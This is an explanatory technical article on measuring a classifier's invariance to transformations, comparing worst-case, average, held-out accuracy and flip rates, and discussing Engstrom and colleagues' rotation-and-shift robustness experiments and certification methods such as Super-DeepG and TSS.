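# Measuring a classifier's invariance to a family of transformations: worst-case, average and held-out accuracy

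## What the measures are and how they relate

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "bicycle" for a photograph, or "real" or "fake" for a news story. It is invariant to a change in the input if it outputs the same label before and after the change. Developers usually want invariance to some changes, because a tilted photograph of a car still shows a car. Researchers have devised several measures of how invariant a trained classifier is. These measures are closely related, but two of them can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

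All of the measures need a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct labels that were not used in training. They also need a transformation family, a stated set of changes that should not alter the correct label. This set usually includes the identity, which leaves the input unchanged. For photographs, *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives the example of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For news stories, *MANTIS* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, uses three rewrites, which alter a story's writing style, emotional expression or framing without changing whether it is true.

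Developers have two common ways of training for invariance. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training inputs to the training data and keeps their labels. The car then appears upright and on its side, both times as "car", and the fake story appears in its original wording and in a calmer rewrite, both times as "fake". Consistency training adds a penalty whenever the classifier's outputs for an input and its transformed copy differ. If s(x) is the list of scores that the classifier computes for the possible labels before it picks the highest, a training objective that combines the two methods is

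loss on x + loss on t(x) + λ‖s(x) − s(t(x))‖²

where t is the transformation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared several distances for the last term and favoured this squared one. The correct label does not enter into the penalty, which pulls the two lists of scores together whether or not they favour "car". Neither method guarantees success. Shao and colleagues prove that augmentation can even lower accuracy, in cases where the available classifiers can fit the natural inputs but not all of their transformed copies.

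### Invariance without accuracy

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, write the definition of invariance as

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

where f is the classifier, x the input and T the transformation family. Here too the correct label is absent. A classifier that outputs "car" for every photograph satisfies the definition perfectly, for any family one cares to choose, and on a test set with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time.

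This degenerate case appears throughout the literature. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, test language models on reworded versions of true mathematical theorems, and note that a model that always answered "false" would show no variation while getting every theorem wrong. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study a two-class problem from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. They take the error rate under the most damaging change of each of two types, average the two rates, and prove that no classifier can get the average below one half, which is what the constant classifier scores. The problem is artificial, but it shows that a useless classifier can be optimal on a respectable measure of robustness.

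A less extreme case occurs in practice with the method of Singhal and colleagues, which turns every image to a standard view before classifying it, so that the starting orientation doesn't affect the result. If the classifier handles the standard view badly, its output is still invariant but wrong. High accuracy on transformed inputs, in turn, does not establish that a model treats transformed copies of an image alike internally. Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate score based on whether an image's nearest neighbours, in the model's outputs, are its own transformed copies.

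### The formulas

Let the test set contain N inputs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and let e denote the identity transformation. Let c(i, t) be 1 if the classifier f is right on input i after transformation t, meaning f(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, e) | untransformed inputs only |
| Perturbed-sample accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, tᵢ) | one transformation tᵢ per input, fixed or drawn at random |
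| Family average accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ w(t) c(i, t) | the weights w(t) add up to 1 |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minₜ c(i, t) | an input counts only if the classifier is right under every t in the family |
| Held-out transformation accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, u) | u is a related transformation that training did not use |
| Flip rate | (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(t(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)] | 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not |

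If evaluators draw each tᵢ at random with the weights w(t), perturbed-sample accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the family average. It takes less compute than the full average but is noisier.

The family average depends on how its members are weighted, which usually gets too little attention. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested language models on reworded questions. They counted the original wording as one member of the family and averaged within each question before averaging over questions, so that a question with many rewordings did not count for more. Both choices are sensible, and both change the average. The choice of members matters at least as much. Thomas and Thomas sorted their rewordings into eight kinds and found no model that was best on all eight. Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the rewordings that reverse a comparison (from "√x ≥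 0" to "0 ≤ √x") and GPT-4o failed none, while on rewordings that spell out a definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Claude failed 6 to 8%. The number of rewordings of each kind in the test can therefore affect which model scores best.

"Held-out" here refers to the transformation, since the test inputs are new to the classifier under every measure. Whether a transformation is held out depends on how the model was trained, so the same test can be a held-out test for one model but not for another. In one experiment in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), for example, the original training images were handwritten digits rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, and the test images were upright and upside-down digits, which had not appeared in training.

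Authors use "accuracy across all perturbations" for two different quantities: the average accuracy over the family, and the share of items that a model gets right under every member of it. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports the first, in a caption that reads "mean test accuracy across all corruptions". *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, as the share of 158 school problems that a model solves across all three of their Euclidean, coordinate and vector forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60%, 53% and 46% of the problems in the three forms, an average of 53%, but it solved only 40% of them in every form.

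The names of the measures can also be confusing. Jawandhia and colleagues call worst-case accuracy "Invariance@3", Faghih and colleagues call it "reliable capability", and Thomas and Thomas call it "semantic consistency rate". Jawandhia and colleagues also use "Consistency@3", which counts problems on which the model gives the same answer in all three forms, even if that answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 63% on Consistency@3, which includes the roughly 23% of problems on which it gave the same wrong answer three times.

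### Five images, two classifiers

A small invented example makes the differences concrete. There are five test images, a family of four transformations (the identity, t1, t2 and t3) and one held-out transformation. Classifier A is right on images 1 to 3 under the whole family and wrong on images 4 and 5 under the whole family. Under the held-out transformation it is wrong on all five. Classifier B makes four scattered errors within the family:

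| Classifier B | Identity | t1 | t2 | t3 | Right under all four? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Image 2 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| Image 3 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| Image 4 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| Image 5 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Under the held-out transformation B gets four of the five images right. With equal weights on the four members of the family, the scores are:

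| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| Family average accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 60% | 20% |
| Held-out transformation accuracy | 0% | 80% |

B is better on every measure except worst-case accuracy, where A scores three times as high. Someone who expects the transformations to occur by chance would choose B. A might suit someone facing an opponent who can pick the transformation for each image, but only if the opponent has to stay inside the family, because A gets nothing right one step outside it.

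Perturbed-sample accuracy would be an unreliable measure of B's invariance. It is 60% if t2 is applied to every image. If a transformation is drawn at random for each image, it averages 80%, but B would classify every image correctly in about 32% of such tests, because it has a 3/4 chance of being right on each of images 1, 2, 3 and 5 (3/4 to the fourth power). B's family average falls from 80% to 73% if the identity is left out.

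Reversals of this kind occur with real models. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of user requests and scored models by how often an automated judge preferred their answers to those of a reference model. Mistral-7b-instruct beat ChatGPT on the original wordings (24.6% to 17.5%) and on the average over all eleven wordings (21.8% to 20.0%), but ChatGPT led on the worst wording of each request (5.4% to 4.2%). I would not rely on that last gap because it is small, but Mistral's large lead on the original wordings had disappeared.

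### The worst transformation for the test set and for each image

"Worst case" can mean two things, and they give B different scores. B scores 60% under t2, the single transformation that lowers its accuracy most across the whole test set. If the worst transformation is chosen separately for each image, B scores 20%, because it misclassifies image 1 under t3, images 2 and 5 under t2, and image 3 under t1. Worst-case accuracy as defined above always means the per-image score.

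Research on language models has used both. Some studies hold a prompt template fixed for a whole dataset, compare templates and report the lowest score, while others take the worst wording of each question. *ProSA* (2024) argues that comparisons between templates can make a model look robust while its answers to individual questions depend heavily on the wording. For example, B scores 80% under both t1 and t3, so the two look interchangeable, but it fails on image 3 under one and on image 1 under the other.

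Even specialists can easily mix up the two readings. Cao and colleagues report a worst-case score of 9.38% for Llama-2-70B-chat. This is the average, across requests, of the model's score on each request's worst wording. Each request had its own set of paraphrases, so there was no single worst prompt, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) later summarized the result as the model's "worst prompt scoring as low as 9.38%".

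### Bounds

Papers often give only the accuracy under each transformation. Those numbers limit worst-case accuracy to a range but do not determine its exact value.

The upper end comes from the definition. For any input i and any transformation t in the family, minₜ c(i, t) cannot exceed c(i, t), because a minimum is no larger than any of the things it is the minimum of. Averaging over inputs gives

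worst-case accuracy ≤ the lowest single-transformation accuracy.

Jawandhia and colleagues prove the bound this way for their three forms of a problem. Since the lowest of several numbers is at most their average, worst-case accuracy is also at most the family average. The two are equal only when the classifier is right on each input under either every member or none, leaving aside members with zero weight. A is such a classifier, so its first three scores are equal.

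For the lower end, count failures. An input drops out of worst-case accuracy if the classifier is wrong on it under at least one transformation. The number of such inputs is at most the total number of errors under t1, plus those under t2, and so on, because that total counts every failing input at least once. Dividing by N gives

worst-case accuracy ≥ 1 − the sum of the single-transformation error rates.

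B's error rates are 0%, 20%, 40% and 20%, which add up to 80%, so its worst-case accuracy is at least 20%. It is exactly 20% because B misclassifies no image under more than one transformation, so the sum counts no image twice. The upper bound for B is 60%, its accuracy under t2. A's worst-case accuracy equals its upper bound of 60%. A's error rates add up to 160%, so its lower bound is −60%, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be negative.

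If a family has M equally weighted transformations, their error rates sum to M times the average error rate, so worst-case accuracy is at least 1 − M(1 − family average). With a family average of 99%, this bound is 96% for four transformations and falls to zero for a hundred. Adding transformations to a family can raise or lower the average but can never raise worst-case accuracy, so worst-case figures for families of different sizes are hard to compare. When the family is continuous, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees, evaluators cannot check every transformation and have to search for one that causes an error, so the worst-case accuracy they report may be too high.

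For two conditions, if a classifier is right on a of n images before a change and on b after it, the number it gets right both times lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b). *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds within each class, which can narrow the range. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right before the change and 60 after. The number right both times is between 40 and 60. If the images fall into two classes of 50, with 50 and 30 right before and 20 and 40 right after, that number is exactly 20 in the first class and between 20 and 30 in the second, so the total is between 40 and 50.

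Where a model falls within its range depends on whether its errors cluster on the same inputs. Thomas and Thomas give a useful benchmark for this. In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time and right on every wording for 50% of the theorems; for DeepSeek V3 the figures were 96.4% and 82%. With about six wordings per theorem, independent errors would give worst-case accuracies of 0.86⁶, or about 40%, for Haiku and 0.964⁶, or about 80%, for DeepSeek. Most of the 32-point gap between the models in worst-case accuracy therefore comes from the 10-point gap in average accuracy compounding across wordings, as Thomas and Thomas conclude. Compounding does not explain the clustering of errors, which puts Haiku about ten points above the independent case.

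### Counting flips

The flip rate compares two predictions with each other and ignores the correct label, so accuracy does not determine it. Wei and colleagues list the five things that can happen to an image when one transforms it. The prediction can go from right to wrong (a share h of the images), from wrong to right (r), from one wrong label to another (w), or it can stay right (k) or keep the same wrong label (s). Then

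fall in accuracy = h − r

flip rate = h + r + w.

Wrong predictions that become right offset right predictions that become wrong in the change in accuracy, but both count toward the share of predictions changed. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, measured both quantities on classifiers that identify an image from the weights of a small network encoding it. They altered the weights in ways that leave the encoded image unchanged. On 10,000 test images, one such alteration changed 22.0% of a classifier's predictions, while its accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 57.8% to 54.4%. A milder alteration changed 7.3% of the predictions and barely changed accuracy.

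In the five-image example, B classifies every original image correctly, so each of its errors on a transformed image is a flip. Its flip rates are therefore 20%, 40% and 20% under t1, t2 and t3. The example doesn't give enough information to determine A's flip rate. If A's wrong labels for images 4 and 5 never change, its flip rate is 0% and it is fully invariant on this test. If those labels change under the transformations, its flip rate can reach 40% with the same accuracies.

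Studies also differ in what they count as a flip. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), on language models that write checks for chip designs, counts only changes between right and wrong, not switches from one wrong answer to another. Faghih and colleagues use three rates. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer over all wordings. Their flip rate is the share of originally correct questions on which the majority answer is wrong, and they also report the reverse. The third rate is the share of questions with any disagreement among their wordings, which tends to rise with the number of wordings.

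Scores also depend on whether the denominator includes inputs that the model originally got wrong. *MANTIS* reports the share of originally correct news stories for which at least one of the three rewrites changes the prediction. Worst-case accuracy is then original accuracy times one minus this share. Berghoff et al. (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, likewise define their robustness score for traffic-sign classifiers only over images that the model already gets right. On such a scale, A retains 100% of its correct answers and B retains 20%. This restriction usefully separates fragility from inability, but the score doesn't reflect A's errors on two in five of the original images.

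### Label preservation

Every accuracy formula above compares the prediction for a transformed input with the label of the original input. This comparison is fair only if the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the correct label. Shao and colleagues state this as a formal assumption about the data. Most empirical studies also assume it, because it avoids having to relabel the transformed inputs.

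*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) distinguishes three definitions of failure that researchers use: the prediction changes, the new prediction differs from the original input's label, or the new prediction differs from the perturbed input's true label. The third is the one that matters to users, but researchers usually can't measure it because they don't have labels for the perturbed inputs. If the transformation preserves the label, the second and third definitions are equivalent.

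The standard counterexample is a 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, as *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) points out. A classifier that outputs "9" for the rotated image is correct, but the accuracy formulas count an error and the flip rate counts an instability. Data augmentation would do harm here because it would train the classifier on nines labelled "6". *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) drops rotations from its augmentation of house-number photographs for this reason. It also drops sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. Using a smaller range of transformations often solves the problem. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes large rotations as unsafe for digits and rotations of 1 to 30 degrees as helpful for most image tasks.

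Even turning a 6 upside down may not clearly change its label. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* compared predictions for upright and upside-down handwritten digits and found that inversion reduced consistency on 6 and 9 by only 2 to 3%, less than expected. The paper suggests that the network picks up features that people find hard to see. That may be right, since few people write a 9 as an exact upside-down 6.

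The failures are harder to spot in text. Thomas and Thomas checked 129 groups of paraphrases in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning, by looking for rewordings that at least three of four models got wrong after getting the original right. They found four whose meaning had changed. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In their own data, errors were far more common among rewordings that replaced a logical connective, such as "if and only if", where 7 of the 15 they audited were wrong.

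Such mistakes lower worst-case accuracy the most. If one member in a family of four is faulty, a perfect classifier loses a quarter of its credit for that input in the family average, and all of it in worst-case accuracy. Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases with a language model and an automatic test of whether each wording implies the other, then had people check about 1,250 pairs, with 92 to 98% agreement depending on the dataset. If just 2% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, up to 10% of questions could contain a faulty one, by the counting argument behind the lower bound. A model that understood every question perfectly could then have a worst-case accuracy as low as 90%.

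## Small rotations and shifts of images: searching for the worst case

Evaluators who search a family of transformations poorly miss errors and overstate worst-case accuracy. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured the size of this effect in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using a simple family of small rotations and shifts of images. They also scored the same classifiers on random transformations from this family, so their tables report both average and worst-case accuracy. The measured benefit of data augmentation depends on which of the two is used.

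### The family and the grid

The family combines rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to three standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes (32 by 32), and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes (299 by 299 in this study). The largest shift is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet.

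Three numbers describe each transformation: the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring pixels to build the new image. It fills the empty areas at the edges with black.

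For an exhaustive search, Engstrom and colleagues used 5 equally spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations per image. Neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart, and neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the two small collections and 12 pixels on ImageNet. The grid includes the original image, so worst-case accuracy over the grid can't exceed accuracy on the original images.

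### Three searches

Grid search tries all 775 transformations and counts an image as a failure if any of them makes the classifier mislabel it. Worst-of-k search draws k transformations at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs.

Gradient search also needs access to the network's internals. It tries to raise the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Starting from a random angle and shift, the search computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues limited it to 200 steps. It was the obvious method to try because it works well for adversarial pixel noise, where an attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts.

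For classifiers with standard training, the searches gave these accuracies:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation per image | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The random row gives perturbed-sample accuracy, which estimates the family average. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random draw did. Running only the gradient search would have put the classifier's worst-case accuracy at 63%, when it is actually below 3%.

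To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The surface has many separate peaks, many of them low. A search that only climbs stops at the top of whichever peak it started on, and if that peak is low, the classifier may still be right. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles at which a classifier fails on an image also don't form one continuous block, so it can be wrong at one angle and right again a few degrees further on. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that with pixel noise the peaks tend to be about equally high, so it mattered little which one the search reached.

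Exhaustive search is feasible here because there are only three parameters, and 775 evaluations cover their range reasonably well. Searching over the colour values directly would be infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them and even two settings for each would give too many combinations to try.

Weak searches can also rank models wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard CIFAR-10 and MNIST models with ones trained on adversarial pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the standard model scores far higher than the noise-trained one under gradient search (62.69% to 33.24%) but slightly lower under grid search (2.80% to 6.02%). On MNIST, the noise-trained model scores slightly higher than the standard one under gradient search (81.23% to 79.84%) but far lower under grid search (1.20% to 26.02%).

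An ImageNet model trained with rotations and shifts scores 65.96% on the original images and 66.05% under gradient search. Accuracy can be higher under the search only because the search missed failures, including some on untouched images.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), proposed another gradient-based method, ManiFool, which looks for small transformations that fool a network. They found that ImageNet classifiers fail under small and sometimes imperceptible changes. Engstrom and colleagues objected that on such an uneven loss surface it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to what exhaustive search would find. The objection applies to estimates of how robust a network is, but each failure that ManiFool finds is still a real error.

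### How many random draws find a failure

Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong under a share p of the family. A random draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 5% of transformations cause the classifier to get an image wrong, a worst-of-k search with k = 10 random transformations has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding one. The search would count the image as correct about 60% of the time.

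| Share of the family that fails | Found by 1 draw | Found by 10 draws | Found by 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 775 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12% | about 2,300 |

The last row describes an image that fails at a single point of the grid. Finding that point with 95% probability would take about 2,300 random draws from the grid, three times as many tries as checking every point. Random search is efficient only for images that fail at many points.

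Averaged over the test set, the expected worst-of-k accuracy is

(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

where pᵢ is the failing share for image i. With k = 1 this is the family average. As k grows, every image with any failures at all drops out of the sum, and what remains is worst-case accuracy. A worst-of-k score is thus a point somewhere between the two measures, and it means little unless the evaluators state k. For any finite k it overstates worst-case accuracy, apart from luck in the draws.

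The formula also indicates how unevenly the failures are spread. If every CIFAR-10 image failed under 39% of the family, the average for the standard model, only 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%, of the images would pass ten random draws. In fact 20.13% passed, so many images must fail far less often than the average. Nearly all of them still fail somewhere, since only 2.80% pass the whole grid. About 17% of the images therefore passed ten random draws but failed somewhere on the grid.

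### Augmentation and worst-of-10 training

Engstrom and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing how the classifier was trained. In plain augmentation, each training image receives one random transformation from the family at each step. In worst-of-10 training, the program draws ten random transformations of each image, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training, and training on the worst of all 775 grid points would take hundreds of times as long.

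They ran both methods with the test family (30 degrees and 10% shifts) and with a wider one (40 degrees and 13% shifts). Every ImageNet model faced the same test family, with rotations and shifts combined and with each alone:

| ImageNet model | Original | Random | Random shifts | Random rotations | Grid | Grid of shifts | Grid of rotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 73.24% | 67.90% | 31.42% | 60.42% | 44.98% |
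| Standard without random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 66.75% | 62.78% | 16.52% | 45.17% | 34.17% |
| Augmentation, 30° | 65.96% | 68.60% | 70.27% | 69.28% | 32.90% | 45.72% | 47.25% |
| Augmentation, 40° | 66.19% | 67.58% | 69.50% | 68.88% | 33.86% | 44.60% | 48.72% |
| Worst-of-10, 30° | 76.14% | 73.19% | 74.42% | 73.74% | 52.76% | 61.18% | 61.06% |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | 74.64% | 71.36% | 72.86% | 71.95% | 50.23% | 59.34% | 59.23% |

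Augmentation raised worst-case accuracy (the grid column) by only 1.5 points, from 31.42% to 32.90%, and lowered accuracy on the original images by ten points. The random column alone would suggest that augmentation worked, because accuracy there rose from 63.39% to 68.60%. The augmented model is even more accurate on randomly transformed images than on original ones, which could be mistaken for invariance to orientation. For shifts alone, augmentation reduced accuracy on the grid from 60.42% to 45.72%, while accuracy under random shifts fell by only three points.

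Accuracy on random transformations alone also understates the benefit of worst-of-10 training, which beats augmentation by 4.6 points on random transformations but by 19.9 points on the grid. Worst-of-10 training does not lower accuracy on original images, which is 76.14%, compared with 75.96% for the standard model.

The average and the worst case can change so differently because an image counts toward worst-case accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly at every grid point. If training fixes the errors at 300 of the 400 grid points where an image used to fail, the image contributes much more to the average but still nothing to worst-case accuracy. Worst-of-10 training concentrates on the transformations that still cause trouble, while plain augmentation spends most of its steps on transformations that the network already handles.

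Augmentation's ten-point loss on original images is harder to explain. Worst-of-10 training draws from the same transformations and shows no such loss, so the scarcity of upright, centred photographs in training can't fully explain it.

The small gain on the grid is relative to a baseline that already includes some augmentation, since standard ImageNet training uses random cropping, which moves objects around in the frame. Without cropping, grid accuracy is 16.52%, so cropping had already nearly doubled the worst-case score before rotations were added.

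On CIFAR-10 the average is even more misleading. Augmentation raises accuracy on random transformations from 60.93% to 90.92%, slightly above the augmented model's 90.02% on original images. Accuracy on the grid rises from 2.80% to 58.90%, which still leaves about four images in ten with at least one failure. Worst-of-10 training raises this accuracy to 69.17%, or 71.15% with the wider family. On MNIST, plain augmentation largely solves the problem, with 95.79% on the grid.

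Engstrom and colleagues obtained their best results by combining worst-of-10 training with voting. At test time, the program classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the input and outputs the most common label. This combination brought grid accuracy to 56.45% on ImageNet and 81.52% on CIFAR-10. Without worst-of-10 training, voting can reduce accuracy, as it did for the standard MNIST model, whose grid accuracy fell from 26.02% to 18.80%.

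### Cropping, borders and pixel noise

Rotating and shifting an image pushes parts of it out of the frame. If the missing parts held the evidence for the correct label, the transformations would not be label-preserving and the low scores would be unfair. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by surrounding every image with a black margin wide enough that no transformation could cut anything off, and training new models on the padded images. Standard models still did badly, with grid accuracies of 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so lost content can't be the main cause of the low scores.

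In this setting, augmentation raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 15.38% to 28.51%, a gain of about 13 points, compared with 1.5 points in the main experiment. How much augmentation improves worst-case accuracy evidently depends on details such as the margin, so the small gain in the main experiment should not be treated as a general result.

The border fill turned out to matter too. Instead of painting empty areas black, a program can fill them with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Engstrom and colleagues trained augmented CIFAR-10 models with one fill or both and tested them with each:

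| Fill used in training | Random, black | Random, mirrored | Grid, black | Grid, mirrored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 91.09% | 87.67% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 88.43% | 91.05% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Both, alternating at random | 90.98% | 91.28% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

The angles and shifts are the same in every column. Changing only the fill lowers the black-trained model's accuracy by 3.4 points on random transformations and 19.3 points on the grid. This is in effect a held-out transformation test, which the model nearly passes on average but fails in the worst case. Part of what the model learned from augmentation must have been how to handle black corners. Training on both fills recovers most of the lost accuracy. The standard model scores 8.08% on the black-filled grid in this comparison and 2.80% in the main one, so differences of a few points between the two sets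 of results mean little.

Training against pixel noise did not help with rotations and shifts. This method changes every pixel of a training image by a small, bounded amount, chosen to raise the loss, and trains the network on the result. It was the leading defence against adversarial images at the time. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained model scored 58.33% on random rotations and shifts, against 60.93% for the standard model, and 20.98% against 24.71% on the grid of rotations. On the full grid it did slightly better than the standard model, with 6.02% against 2.80%, but this is still too low to be useful in practice. On MNIST, noise training lowered accuracy on the grid of shifts from 89.80% to 34.13%. When an attacker combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone.

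Robustness to shifts does not guarantee robustness to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes an architectural change that makes image networks much less sensitive to shifts. The modified networks gained no significant protection against rotation or scaling, and one variant was less stable under rotation than the unmodified network. Evaluators therefore have to test each kind of transformation that matters to them.

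### Certification: covering the gaps in the grid

Even a grid search can miss failures, because a classifier can classify an image correctly at all 775 grid points and still misclassify it between two of them. The gaps are largest on ImageNet, where the grid tests 25 of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 whole-pixel shifts in the allowed range. A shift of one pixel can be enough to change a prediction. Grid accuracy is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy for the full family. A finer grid can lower this limit, but the true worst-case accuracy may still be below it.

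Certification supplies a lower limit. A certificate for an image is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label under every transformation in a continuous range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a method finds such a proof. Methods can fail to prove things that are true, so

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any search.

The proofs rely on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast something can change. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50 when the image is rotated by 10 degrees, and its brightness can't change by more than 0.04 per degree. Then its brightness stays between 0.48 and 0.52 at every angle from 9.5 to 10.5 degrees, including angles that nobody tested.

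Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, apply this idea to whole images. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their program, Super-DeepG, splits the range of angles into short intervals and handles each interval as follows:

1. It rotates the image to a few sample angles. For each pixel it fits one straight line below the sampled brightness values and one above them, as functions of the angle.
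2. It computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the pixel's brightness can stray from the lines between samples.
3. It moves the two lines apart by enough to cover the largest possible deviation. Every rotated image in the interval now lies between the lines.
4. A verification program carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer. This gives the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each other label.

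An image is certified for an interval if the correct label's lowest score over that interval is higher than every other label's highest score. To be certified for the whole range, the image must be certified for every interval in it.

On 100 MNIST digits, one network had an original accuracy of 98% and, for rotations of up to 30 degrees, a certified accuracy of 98% using intervals of 1 degree. These are upper and lower limits, so the worst-case accuracy on those digits is exactly 98%. With intervals of 6 degrees, the same network's certified accuracy fell to 86% because the bounds were looser. The method found no proof for the uncertified images, but the classifier may well be right on all their rotations.

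Larger images are harder to certify. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images, and the network's original accuracy was 74%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The MNIST certificates took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the older program DeepG. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presented a verifier fast enough to run during training, so that a network could learn to be certifiable as well as accurate.

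A different method reaches full-size ImageNet. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certify a "smoothed" classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and outputs the label that the underlying network favours on average. Smoothing limits how abruptly the output can change. If the top label has probability at least p_A under the noise and the runner-up at most p_B, the smoothed prediction stays the same for any change to the pixels with total size below

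R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.

A rotation by 30 degrees changes the pixels too much for this to help directly. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and compute an upper limit, again from a Lipschitz constant, on how much any rotated image in the range can differ from the nearest of these sampled rotations. If that limit is below the smallest R among the sampled rotations, and all of them receive the correct label, then the image also receives the correct label at every angle in between. The probabilities are estimated from random draws of noise, so each certificate has a small chance, set at 0.1%, of being wrong.

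For ImageNet rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier had an accuracy of 46.2% on the original images and 37.8% under the strongest attack tried, with a certified accuracy of 30.4%. Its worst-case accuracy on the 500 test images therefore lies between about 30% and 38%. An ordinary network scored 74.4% on the original images and 37.0% under attack. The smoothed classifier is therefore almost equal to the ordinary network under attack and 28 points less accurate on the original images, but only the smoothed classifier has a proven lower limit on its worst-case accuracy.

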